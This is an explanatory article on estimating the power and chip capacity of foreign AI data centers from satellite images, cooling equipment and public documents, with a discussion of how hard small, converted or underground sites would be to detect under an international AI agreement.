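# Estimating the Capacity of Foreign AI Data Centers from Satellites and Open Sources

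## What is being estimated, and what the host withholds

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of computers that train and run AI systems. Analysts measure its capacity either in megawatts (MW) of electricity or by the number and speed of its specialized AI chips, called accelerators. For a site in China or the Gulf, they usually have to estimate these figures from outside. They count cooling equipment in satellite images and read company announcements and local government notices, then estimate the site's power from this evidence and its chips from the power. A non-cooperating host is a country that allows outsiders no inspections of the site and gives them no reliable permits or electricity-meter data for it.

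The heat from AI chips makes it possible to estimate a data center's capacity from satellite images, even though the chips themselves are never visible. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer from a research institute that keeps a public database of such sites, a standard rack of 72 Nvidia chips is a little over two meters tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts (kW). A rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses about 10 kW. At such high densities, the machines that expel the heat generally stand outdoors, on the roof or along the walls, where satellites can photograph them.

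### Five quantities that share one word

News reports use "capacity" to mean at least five different things, and much of the confusion about foreign AI data centers comes from mixing them up. The figures can differ widely for a single site. In a hypothetical example, an owner announces a 100 MW data center, meaning 100 MW for the computers alone.

| Quantity | At the invented site | How it comes about |
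|---|---|---|
| Announced capacity | 100 MW | The owner plans four halls of 25 MW each |
| Built capacity | 50 MW | Two halls have cooling and power; the other two are still foundations |
| Current load | 34 MW | The operator has filled 80% of the finished halls, with 40 MW of equipment, and not all of it is working flat out |
| Accelerator count | 20,000 | 40 MW at 2 kW per accelerator, including its share of server and network |
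| Total computing performance | 15,000 H100-equivalents | Each chip has three quarters of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, the usual unit of comparison |

A reader might divide the announced 100 MW by 2 kW per chip and assume each chip is two and a half times as fast as an H100. The resulting estimate would be 125,000 H100-equivalents, more than eight times the true value, even though the owner didn't lie and the division was correct.

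Gaps of this size occur at real sites. Lebanon24's Arabic report *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* summarizes an investigation by Al Jazeera's open-source unit into a campus that the Chinese group Envision is building at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. Envision plans more than 2,000 MW and room for up to a million AI processors, but the first phase, which went to customers in late October 2026, has about 200 MW.

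Even two announced figures for one site may describe different stages of it. TechNode (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei accelerators at a site in Inner Mongolia whose eventual power is on the scale of a gigawatt (1,000 MW). Dividing the power by the number of accelerators gives about 6 kW each, but this is not a meaningful estimate because those chips would account for only part of the finished site.

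A data center with more power does not always have more computing performance, because chips differ in how much computation they get from a watt. In Epoch AI's database, Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW for computers, while Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has 946 MW. Yet Colossus 2 has more computing performance, equivalent to 1,112,000 H100s against 818,000 at New Carlisle. Chip counts can also mislead in either direction, because chips differ in performance. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish summary of Epoch's study of Huawei's campus at Horinger, puts the number there at about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the performance of about 81,000 H100s.

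Load is the hardest of the five to pin down because it changes over time. Clusters that train models often run near their peak for long periods, according to Uptime Institute's *Capacity allocation and the next generation of AI-era KPIs* (2026), while computers that answer users' requests behave more like conventional ones. Epoch AI states that average consumption over time is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. So a low reading on one night cannot show whether a hall is half empty or full of computers that are mostly idle.

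### IT power and facility power

The table lists IT power in megawatts, which is the peak electrical power available to servers, storage and networking. Facility power is IT power plus the power used for cooling and lighting and lost in power conversion. Announcements often omit whether a figure is IT power or facility power.

The ratio between them has a name that invites a second confusion. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, compares energy over a period:

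PUE = total energy the facility uses ÷ energy the IT equipment uses

Peak PUE compares capacities:

peak PUE = facility power capacity ÷ IT power capacity

Suppose the two finished halls of the invented site, with their 50 MW of IT power, have cooling and electrical equipment for a total draw of 70 MW. Peak PUE is then 1.4. Over a year the site might use 375 gigawatt-hours, of which 300 go to the computers, and that makes its PUE 1.25. The second figure is lower because designers size cooling for the hottest days and most days are milder. (Those 375 gigawatt-hours come to an average of 43 MW, or 61% of the 70 MW capacity, near the bottom of Epoch's typical range.)

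Outside analysts rarely know a foreign site's peak PUE, so they assume one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless evidence about a particular site suggests another value. These defaults are based on reported averages of 1.44 across data centers of 30 MW or more in an Uptime Institute survey and 1.09 across Google's own fleet in 2025, with some allowance for higher peak values. The choice affects the estimate less than most other unknowns do. If a site can draw 100 MW in total, a peak PUE of 1.2 leaves 83 MW for the computers, and a peak PUE of 1.4 leaves 71 MW. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database total 19.6 gigawatts of facility power and 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, a ratio of 1.3.

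### From a picture to a number of chips

The estimate takes five steps. The analyst first finds the site through an announcement, a news story, an existing list, or a search of images around a town named in a report. The second step is to record the number and type of cooling units, the number of fans on each, the number of backup generators beside the halls, and the size of the substation, which lowers grid voltage for the site. The analyst then infers power from this equipment, mainly by estimating how much heat the cooling units can remove. The fourth step is to infer the type of chip, which the images don't show directly. Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner is likely to have bought and assumes they go into service one quarter after the sale. Finally, the analyst estimates the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.

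An error early in the chain affects every later estimate. Misidentifying the chip type makes the chip count and performance figure wrong but doesn't affect the power estimate, which is one reason to trust published megawatts more than published chip totals.

An analyst can also work backwards along the chain, calculating IT power from the number and type of chips when an owner discloses them. Epoch considers the result more trustworthy than an estimate from cooling equipment, though harder to get. In the United States, analysts can use such disclosures to check the forward chain, but they mostly lose that check when a host doesn't cooperate.

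### What the paper trail supplies

An analyst of an American site can start with many documents. Backup diesel generators pollute, so their owners normally need an air-quality permit, and the permit file shows how many generators the owner plans and how large each one is. Owners often design the generators to carry the site's full peak load, and when they do, the generators' total capacity indicates facility power. Epoch warns, however, that backup capacity at the largest AI sites increasingly falls short of the peak. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name. Tax-abatement agreements help in some cases. Utilities and grid operators also release information. The Memphis utility, for example, marked two substations for xAI's first Colossus site on a Google Earth image and gave their capacities, 8 MW and 150 MW. For OpenAI's Stargate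 site at Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six separate values for the facility power of one building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

American permits and filings can also be inaccurate, because plans change after owners file them and some owners build things they have no permit for. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that photographs from a chartered flight showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus in 2025, when the available permits covered 15. Even so, there were permits to compare the photographs with.

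In China much of this is missing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* draws on imagery, Epoch's cooling model, company disclosures, and the availability and efficiency of chips, but does not list permits among its sources. Chinese authorities do publish some information, such as a local government's announcement around September 23, 2026 of a "completion acceptance filing" for one of the Horinger buildings. Epoch took the date from the notice, but assumed that the building was structurally complete and that servers would take three more months to install. Another Chinese figure puts the share of racks that hold equipment at about 76% across the whole surrounding district. Epoch applies this share to each Huawei building because it has no figure for the individual buildings.

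In the Gulf, by contrast, owners announce a great deal, and some of it is wrong. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a site at Ajman with 20 halls of 5 MW each, to open by the third quarter of 2025. On April 21, 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations. Later images are stronger evidence, since some building could have happened in those 18 days. The Federation of American Scientists judged from them that the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Its study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". The original opening date is harder to defend, because by April the company itself had moved completion of an "initial project phase" to December 2026.

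### What the images resolve, and what they cost

Most of this work uses optical imagery, which means photographs taken from orbit in sunlight. Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites pass over often, and their 10-meter images are free. Commercial firms such as Airbus and Vantor sell images at 50 or 30 centimeters (cm). A single Sentinel-2 pixel covers as much ground as 400 pixels at 50 cm, or about 1,100 at 30 cm.

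Image resolution limits which cooling equipment an analyst can count and measure. The cooling-tower fans at one Google site in Nebraska are 5.5 meters across. In a Sentinel-2 image, such a fan is about half a pixel wide, too small to see. It spans 11 pixels at 50 cm resolution and about 18 at 30 cm, enough for an analyst to count and measure it. Air-cooled chillers, the other common type of outdoor cooling machine, have many much smaller fans, which are near the limit of what an analyst can make out even at 30 cm.

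Analysts therefore use free images to date construction and paid ones to estimate capacity. Sentinel-2 images show when crews clear land and when large buildings go up. At Ajman, the free image from October 14, 2024, one day before the announcement, shows the outline of the site and a dark line across it. Only a sharper image a month later showed that the line was the start of a road. At 50 cm resolution, analysts can recognize substations, rows of generators and cooling towers. Good images taken before the roof goes on may also reveal the floor layout, and hence how many rows of racks the owner intends to install.

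Satellite images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, the Federation of American Scientists reports, and a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Google Earth offers sharp older images for free, but the user cannot choose the date. Epoch's database has seven high-resolution images of Horinger. At those prices, a small institute can easily afford to follow one campus, but searching a whole province at 30 cm resolution would cost far more.

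Buyers cannot always get satellite images, even when they can afford them. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reported that both major American suppliers, Planet and Vantor, began to delay or block images of the Middle East after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Planet made its hold indefinite on April 4 at the US government's request, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026), and journalists turned to Airbus, Asian vendors and the free European satellites. SatNews (2026) reported that by July 5 Planet had reopened its archive, including images from the months of the blackout. For someone following a data center in the Gulf, the blackout was mainly a delay, because construction completed in April would still be there in July.

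### Who wants the estimates

How accurate an estimate must be depends on who will use it. American officials who decide which chips China may buy want to know how much computing power it already has. The Council on Foreign Relations argued against loosening controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, saying that three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate of the national total, and offers a public one in case it does not. Arguments about national totals can hold despite large errors at any one site. Epoch estimates that Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and if the true share were 14%, Horinger would still be far behind.

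Verifying a possible international agreement on AI is much more demanding. Satellites could help check the sites that a government declares, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes. For example, if a site declared as 50 MW has cooling for 150 MW, that is a reason to send inspectors. Finding undeclared sites is harder, and the difficulty rises quickly as the permitted size falls. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the power draw of a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 MW, and at least several hundred data centers worldwide are that size. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents draws 1 MW and could also be mistaken for a hospital, hotel or cold-storage warehouse. Even with good images, satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International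 Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, likewise expect coarse measurements of energy use to catch only large violations.

Forecasters often care more about when capacity opens than about its exact size in megawatts. Large sites open in stages, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) notes that companies do not always make the stages clear when they announce the total. Epoch projects that IT power at Horinger will rise from 170 MW to 351 MW in early 2028, and more than two thirds of that increase depends on when a single building, under construction in August 2026, opens. For a forecaster of AI progress, a 20% error in that building's power would matter less than a one-year error in its opening date. A grid planner would also want an accurate power estimate, given as facility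 power rather than IT power.

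## Finding data centers, and which ones escape notice

Analysts use satellite images less for finding data centers than for measuring them. They usually read about a site first, then look for it in the images. The Federation of American Scientists considers optical imagery "not well suited" to finding data centers from scratch, because fresh images are harder to get than archived ones and a finished site changes little from month to month.

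### Starting from text

Epoch AI gets its leads from company announcements, news outlets, social media, other firms' databases and its own earlier list of chip clusters. OpenAI's campus at Abilene was already on that list. Epoch learned of Amazon's sites in Mississippi from the *New York Times*.

The Mississippi lead identified only a county. Epoch's staff searched Google Earth images of a large part of Madison County until they found a big patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it could be data centers, and they matched an Amazon data center that the staff had already identified in Indiana. The comparison worked because large cloud companies repeat their designs. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) also relies on this repetition. The researchers mapped addresses from vendors' lists, matched each address to a building outline,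 and then checked by eye that the building could reasonably be a hyperscale data center. They warn that a listed address may belong to another building on the campus, and that the newest facilities may not appear in the imagery yet.

While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch's staff also found Amazon and Microsoft data centers they hadn't known about. When they can't find a site in the images, they use AI tools to look for a document, often a permit, that gives a more precise address.

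Even in the United States, documents about data centers can be hard to find. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, a vendor's account of building its own tracker, notes that the country has public lists of planned power projects but not of planned data centers. Developers often work through holding companies for as long as they can. Meta, for instance, has used the name Wildcat LLC.

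For China, an analyst has fewer documents but a better idea of where to look. A national plan called East Data, West Compute steers investment toward ten clusters, including Horinger and Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. In *Mapping China's inland data centers*, Stokols locates projects in these clusters from news reports and company announcements. Local officials also advertise to attract investors, using names such as China Cloud Valley for Horinger's district and Grassland Big Data Valley in Ulanqab. Even when a host withholds permits and meter readings, it may hold ceremonies for new projects. At Huawei's Horinger campus, according to Epoch AI, crews began clearing land in October 2023 after an official ceremony.

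Leads of this kind favor sites that somebody wanted to publicize, and Stokols notes that developers had not broken ground on some of the announced projects he counted. They also miss some sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, and acknowledges that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news story, rumor or earlier list. It worries most about sites below 100 MW, which could add up to a lot of computing power.

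### What separates a data center from a warehouse

From above, data halls, warehouses and factories all have large, flat, pale roofs, but their surroundings differ. The Federation of American Scientists takes a building of that size for a warehouse if it has only trucks and loading bays along its edges.

Epoch AI looks for buildings that combine cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Cooling equipment usually appears as rectangular units on the roof or along the walls, with fans on top that sometimes look like dark holes. Backup generators are thinner rectangles in evenly spaced rows beside the hall. Unlike the cooling units, they have no visible fans, though exhaust stacks may stick up from them. A substation in the United States is normally an open gray slab with steel frames, transformers and cables on it. Many other buildings have some of these features, such as factories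 with substations and hospitals with cooling units and generators, but far fewer have all three on a large scale.

The substation is a less reliable clue abroad. Chinese builders often put a rectangular building over it, so an analyst has to look for the cables coming out. The Federation of American Scientists also describes indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates and suggests heat, noise or a compact type of switchgear as possible reasons. If a large hall in Ohio didn't have the gray slab of a substation nearby, an analyst would have reason to doubt that it was a data center, but the same absence would mean very little in Ajman or Horinger.

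Cooling equipment is the most telling of the three features, but Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI says such a building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators, but expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power per rack. For now, an analyst who required visible fans would miss many Amazon data centers.

Cooling per unit of floor area also helps distinguish AI halls from ordinary server halls. An ordinary hall with 500 racks at 10 kW each produces 5 MW of heat, while an AI hall with 500 racks at 100 kW each produces 50 MW. The roofs might be the same size, but the AI hall needs ten times as much cooling equipment around it. Epoch AI used this difference at Horinger, where crews started clearing three zones at the same time. The West and South zones later had enough cooling for AI work and the North zone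 did not, so Epoch's estimate includes only buildings in the West and South.

This test can go wrong in two ways. Heat doesn't reveal what a chip is computing, so a dense supercomputer for weather forecasting would look like an AI hall. Builders also install cooling in stages. One South-zone building at Horinger was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, which came later. An analyst with only an image from that month would have underestimated how much heat the building was meant to produce.

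### Dating a site by its construction

Data centers are built in a fairly regular order. The Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages: site clearing, planning of the data hall, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and substations, and commissioning. An analyst dates a stage by finding the last image without it and the first image with it. At Ajman, an image from August 22, 2025, shows steelwork and exposed foundations, and one from November 13 shows a roof well under way, so most of the roofing happened within those 83 days. Free Sentinel-2 images from the weeks between could narrow the range if clouds didn't block the view.

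In the earliest stages of construction, an analyst can see that someone is building, but not what. On May 3, 2024, five months before Khazna announced the Ajman project, the site already had two fenced construction yards with vehicles and white storage units. The nearest large development was a housing estate, and nothing in the image pointed to a data center. The cooling equipment and generators that identify a data center appear near the end of construction. Until then, an analyst mostly depends on an announcement, a permit or a familiar floor plan to know what a site will become.

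Analysts also use a site's current stage to forecast when it will open, but build times vary widely. The Federation's study puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months, which made Khazna's original promise of 15 months look doubtful from the start. For the American campuses that Epoch AI tracked in November 2025, the time from the start of construction to a full gigawatt of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, based partly on owners' projections. At Horinger, 20 months passed between the first clearing and the first working building. Companies also pause construction, as Microsoft did in January 2025 with the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin.

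The final stage, installing and testing servers, happens indoors. Horinger's first building looked structurally complete in an image from February 24, 2025, but Epoch AI saw no signs that it was running until June 11. The operator may have spent most of those three and a half months on this work, or the building may have started running earlier, between images.

### The argument that a large build-out cannot stay secret

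When Epoch AI introduced its database, it wrote that "it's hard to hide the massive chillers" that keep such expensive equipment from overheating. Much of the hope that satellites can expose a rival's largest AI projects depends on this idea. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A large amount of AI computing needs a large amount of power.
2. A large amount of power needs equipment that stands in view.
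3. Somebody will notice that equipment.
4. An analyst who examines it can recognize what it is for.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true of the same site, as they probably are for a very large campus. The table shows how well each premise holds for such a campus and in four harder cases.

| Site | Needs large power | Equipment in view | Somebody notices | Purpose recognizable |
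|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigawatt campus | Yes | Yes | Very likely | Yes, though the user may be unknown |
| 10 MW site (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) | Moderate | Usually | Unlikely without a lead | Usually as a data center, rarely as an AI one |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Yes, but not for AI | Yes | Likely if large | Often uncertain |
| Reused industrial building | Depends on the chips inside | Yes at 100 MW, less so at a few MW | Less likely, since crews clear no land | Depends on what the owner adds outside |
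| Underground site | Depends on the chips inside | Only in part | Most likely during construction | Poor |

The link between computing and power is the firmest part of the argument, but the power needed for a given amount of computing varies with the chip. *How to Catch a GPU* uses a figure of about 1 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch's figures for Horinger, where the chips are less efficient, come to about 2.1 kW of IT power for each. A Chinese owner with those chips would need about 21 MW for the same 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would make the site larger and more conspicuous. More efficient chips would let owners fit the same computing power into smaller buildings.

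This premise is also about total power, which can be spread across many places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that advances in distributed training, in which computers in different places train one model together, will let many data centers work as if they were one. It mentions facilities of perhaps 5,000 chips each. So the argument that a large build-out can't stay secret applies to large sites, but not necessarily to a hundred 10 MW sites, which together use as much power as a gigawatt campus but are each far harder to notice.

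The premise about visible equipment is nearly as strong, because almost all the electricity that enters a data center becomes heat that has to be removed. A gigawatt campus uses as much electricity as about a million American homes. Epoch AI says cooling with no clear footprint outside the building is rare in modern AI data centers. Even xAI's first Colossus site, at only about 300 MW, is large enough for Epoch AI to have measured its area on free 10-meter satellite images, with some help from published photos and blueprints.

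Outside analysts would probably notice a secret gigawatt campus before it opened, provided that someone was checking that region for new construction. Building Stargate Abilene takes a few thousand construction workers and around two years, according to Epoch AI, and utilities, suppliers and neighbors all learn about a project like that. A closed government could keep its local press quiet, but the Sentinel-2 satellites would still pass over every few days throughout construction. However, a list of discovered gigawatt campuses cannot show how many remain undiscovered. China has so far tended to publicize its large campuses, and there is no public case of a government trying to build one in secret, successfully or not.

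A data center with hundreds of megawatts of cooling around it is easy to recognize, since hardly any other kind of building has that much. But analysts may not learn who uses the site. Epoch AI notes that AI companies rent computing power from cloud companies under arrangements that are often secret.

### Ten megawatts, and the crowd around it

A 10 MW data center still shows physical signs. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that a facility of this size fits into about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. Such a facility sheds its heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW of heat, so they are mostly found at big buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of the rest. A group of cooling towers next to a small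 building is therefore unusual enough to investigate.

A cooling tower is a weaker clue for someone searching a whole country. If a country has a million smaller commercial buildings and 3% of them have a cooling tower, an analyst has 30,000 buildings to rule out. Many of those towers are small rooftop units that look different from the tall, ground-mounted arrays at a data center. An analyst can see the difference when examining one building, but first needs a reason to examine it.

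There are also many ordinary data centers of the same size. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate by the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW (70% confidence interval). The true number is probably higher because the estimate leaves out some companies' private data centers and some Chinese ones. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 large and very large data centers in China alone in 2023, though those categories may not start at 10 MW. An analyst who found a new 10 MW site in a Chinese cluster would most likely record it as another data center, unable to tell whether it held 10,000 AI chips or a bank's servers.

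The visual evidence gets weaker as sites shrink. Sites of 1 MW usually use an air-cooled chiller like those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100 kW, roughly 100 H100-equivalents, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter container whose outdoor units resemble commercial air conditioning. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above that size. A utility could look for customers who use the same amount of power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. However, a non-cooperating host is unlikely to provide the utility's help, and cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges also have steady loads.

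### Cryptocurrency mines

A cryptocurrency mine is a building or yard full of specialized computers that earn digital currency by doing repetitive calculations around the clock. Like an AI data center, it draws steady power and needs a lot of cooling. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. The sites average 75 MW each, and the largest reach 500 MW.

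An AI site can be confused with a hospital only when it is small, but mines are big enough that an AI site of 75 or even 500 MW might be mistaken for a mine, or a mine for an AI site. Wrongly counting all 137 mines as AI data centers would add more than ten gigawatts to the American total, which is over half the facility power of all the sites worldwide in Epoch's database.

Backup generators may help distinguish AI data centers from cryptocurrency mines. A miner who loses power for an hour loses little more than an hour's income, and so has less reason to buy rows of diesel generators. A site with a substation and many fans but no generators may therefore be a mine. This clue is becoming less reliable as the largest AI sites use less backup power. Company records and the date of construction are probably better evidence than the image.

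### Reused industrial buildings

xAI put its first Colossus site into a former appliance factory in Memphis. There was no land to clear and no shell to build, so an analyst who monitored Memphis for new construction of that kind would have missed the start of the project. The roof was already there.

The changes outside were still easy to see. The small substation next to the old factory could not supply nearly enough power, so xAI needed two much larger ones. In an image from October 2025, the Federation of American Scientists identified three substations, gas turbines, rows of backup generators, cooling towers and air-cooled chillers around the building. The second premise therefore holds for a conversion of this size, because the power and cooling equipment is new and stands outside, even though the building is old.

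A conversion of a few megawatts could look very different, since an old factory may already have a suitable grid connection and some cooling. According to the Federation's study, smaller data centers in existing buildings or city centers may lack the clear visual signs of a large campus. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) compares several kinds of concealed site and concludes that a data center in an ordinary industrial building would be the easiest for a government to build without attracting attention. Deliveries and staff would look normal there. The paper compares how easy each kind of site is to build and run, but it does not test how often analysts would spot one.

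### Underground and underwater sites

Underground data centers are the hardest kind on land to identify from visible equipment. Analysts can't see the hall and may see only part of the machinery that serves it. But the site still has to release heat and bring in power, chips and staff. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites more practical than underwater ones, chiefly because technicians can reach the hardware.

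Satellites are most likely to detect a site while it is being dug, but a large excavation could equally be a mine, a tunnel or a military shelter. Sensors that pick up vibrations from pumps and fans could help identify the site, but they have to be close to it. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore describes them as a way to confirm a suspicion, and of little use for finding sites.

Existing underwater data centers are tiny by AI standards. The largest working load that Teague and colleagues report is 2.3 MW, at a partly submerged site off Shanghai. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW. They think power and cooling could be arranged underwater at that scale, but that repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Fixing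 network faults often means unplugging a part by hand or cleaning dust off a cable. Frequent repair visits by ship would give observers more chances to notice the site.

Construction would give analysts another chance to detect a submerged cluster. One of that size needs heavy steel vessels from a small number of shipyards and power cables laid by specialized ships. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, including those that lay only fiber. Analysts already track shipyards and ships by satellite. Teague and colleagues conclude that detection is much more likely during construction or maintenance than during normal operation, and that a government trying to hide a data center would probably build it on land.

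*How to Catch a GPU* judges that outsiders cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Because secret data centers are hard to rule out, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that governments treat the search for them as a supplement and rely mainly on tracking AI chips from the factory onward, since only a few companies make the chips.

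### Searching by machine

Software could in principle scan the images that no human has time to examine, but the public evidence that this works for data centers is thin. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published an image classifier in 2025, and *How to Catch a GPU* reports its results. The classifier found every data center above 10 MW in Clymer's sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The paper bases its estimate of the smallest reliably detectable site, 10,000 H100-equivalents, largely on this test, and acknowledges that it has only this one analysis. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be well below 10 MW.

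A classifier can find every real site and still raise many false alarms. Suppose a region has 200,000 large buildings, 100 of which are AI data centers. A classifier that finds all 100 but also wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would produce about 2,100 candidates. Only one in 21 would be real, and people would have to check them all, probably with paid images.

Searches for other kinds of structures have got further. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), a worldwide map of solar and wind installations made from satellite images, reports that an earlier search for solar installations used 550 terabytes of imagery, a million hours of processor time and 20,000 hours on graphics chips. That isn't much computing by current standards, as a cluster of 10,000 chips could supply the graphics-chip time in two hours. Collecting labeled examples from many landscapes and removing false alarms from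 the results are harder. Earth Genome's *Finding 5 billion chickens with human-in-the-loop AI model tuning via Earth Index* describes a tool, Earth Index, that searches for objects similar to a few examples the user clicks on a satellite map. Earth Genome used it to look for industrial poultry farms in the American southeast, where public records in some states are hard to find.

Data centers are harder to find automatically because there are far fewer examples to train a program on, and their designs differ between owners and countries. A program trained on American sites might rely on spotting an open-air substation and then do badly in China. Some studies that sound like automated searches also start from a list of known sites. For example, *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026) groups known data centers into hexagonal map cells and uses a classifier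 to sort the cells by size, not to search for unlisted data centers. It labels 40 cells as hyperscale and 151 as smaller, and leaves 3 uncertain.

The price of imagery is another obstacle. Inner Mongolia covers about 1.2 million square kilometers, so even at $15 per square kilometer, the low end of the usual range, one set of commercial images would cost about $18 million. A cheaper approach would be to look for new construction in free images and buy sharp ones only for the places that stand out. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* offers some support for the first step. He measured how green the ground was in Sentinel-2 images of large American data centers and found a detectable construction date between 2020 and 2025 at 19 of them. Fourteen had lost substantial vegetation.

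Those were known sites, however, and a new warehouse would produce a similar signal. The signal would be weaker in a desert like the one around Ajman, which has little vegetation to lose. A search for cleared land would also miss a data center in an old factory.

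## Estimating power from cooling equipment

Analysts usually estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that servers use becomes heat. If the equipment removes less heat than the servers give off, the data hall gets hotter until the chips slow down or switch off. A building that can remove only 50 MW of heat therefore cannot run 60 MW of servers for long.

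Cooling capacity sets only an upper limit on power, since an owner can install 50 MW of cooling and then put in 20 MW of servers. This makes cooling equipment most useful for testing claims that seem too high. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that a satellite image from Epoch AI suggested the site had only 350 MW of cooling. Musk's company advertised 550,000 Nvidia chips there. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites a stock-market filing by SpaceX that gives about 210 MW for the first 110,000 chips. At that rate, 550,000 chips would need 1,050 MW, more than the site could have cooled even with twice the estimated capacity.

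### Telling the machines apart from above

An air-cooled chiller works like a large refrigerator. A compressor pumps heat out of the water that cools the data hall, and fans blow outside air over coils to carry the heat away. From above, the chiller looks like a long box with a grid of small fans on top. The chillers at Stargate Abilene stand in a row, and each has 24 fans.

A cooling tower sprays warm water over a porous filling while a fan moves air through it. Some of the water evaporates, which carries away heat. Towers often serve water-cooled chillers, which the Federation of American Scientists says are generally indoors, where satellites can't see them.

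A dry cooler sends warm fluid through coils and blows outside air over them, like a car radiator. It has no compressor and evaporates no water. When the fluid is a refrigerant that turns from gas to liquid in the coils, engineers call the machine an air-cooled condenser. Colossus 2 has both chillers and large arrays of these condensers.

| Machine | How the heat leaves | What an image shows | Easily confused with |
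|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | Compressor, then outside air over coils | Long box with a grid of small fans | A generator, if the image is too coarse to show the fans |
| Cooling tower with fans on top | Evaporation | Square or rectangular block with one or more large round fans | Dry cooler |
| Cooling tower with fans at the side or bottom | Evaporation | Metal grid on top, with pipes or a fan housing beside it | Other roof machinery |
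| Dry cooler or air-cooled condenser | Outside air over coils | Array of large fans | Cooling tower |

A plume of condensed vapor is a good sign of a cooling tower, because a dry cooler releases no water. But plumes form only in some weather, so an image without one doesn't rule out a tower. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video of American sites to identify the exact type of cooling equipment. Side views of Chinese sites are harder to get, but possible. Reporters for CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* drove for miles between unfinished data centers at Ulanqab.

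### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates the cooling capacity of each machine with a regression, a formula fitted to known examples. Its staff gathered manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and looked for visible features that correlate with capacity. They use the number and diameter of the fans and the floor area of the whole unit. The formula for air-cooled chillers uses the number of fans, and cooling towers have a separate formula.

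Two more steps lead from the machines to the power of the site:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for indoor heat from sources other than servers, such as power supplies and lights. Cooling capacity therefore has to be somewhat larger than IT power, but it is still smaller than facility power, which includes the electricity that runs the cooling equipment.

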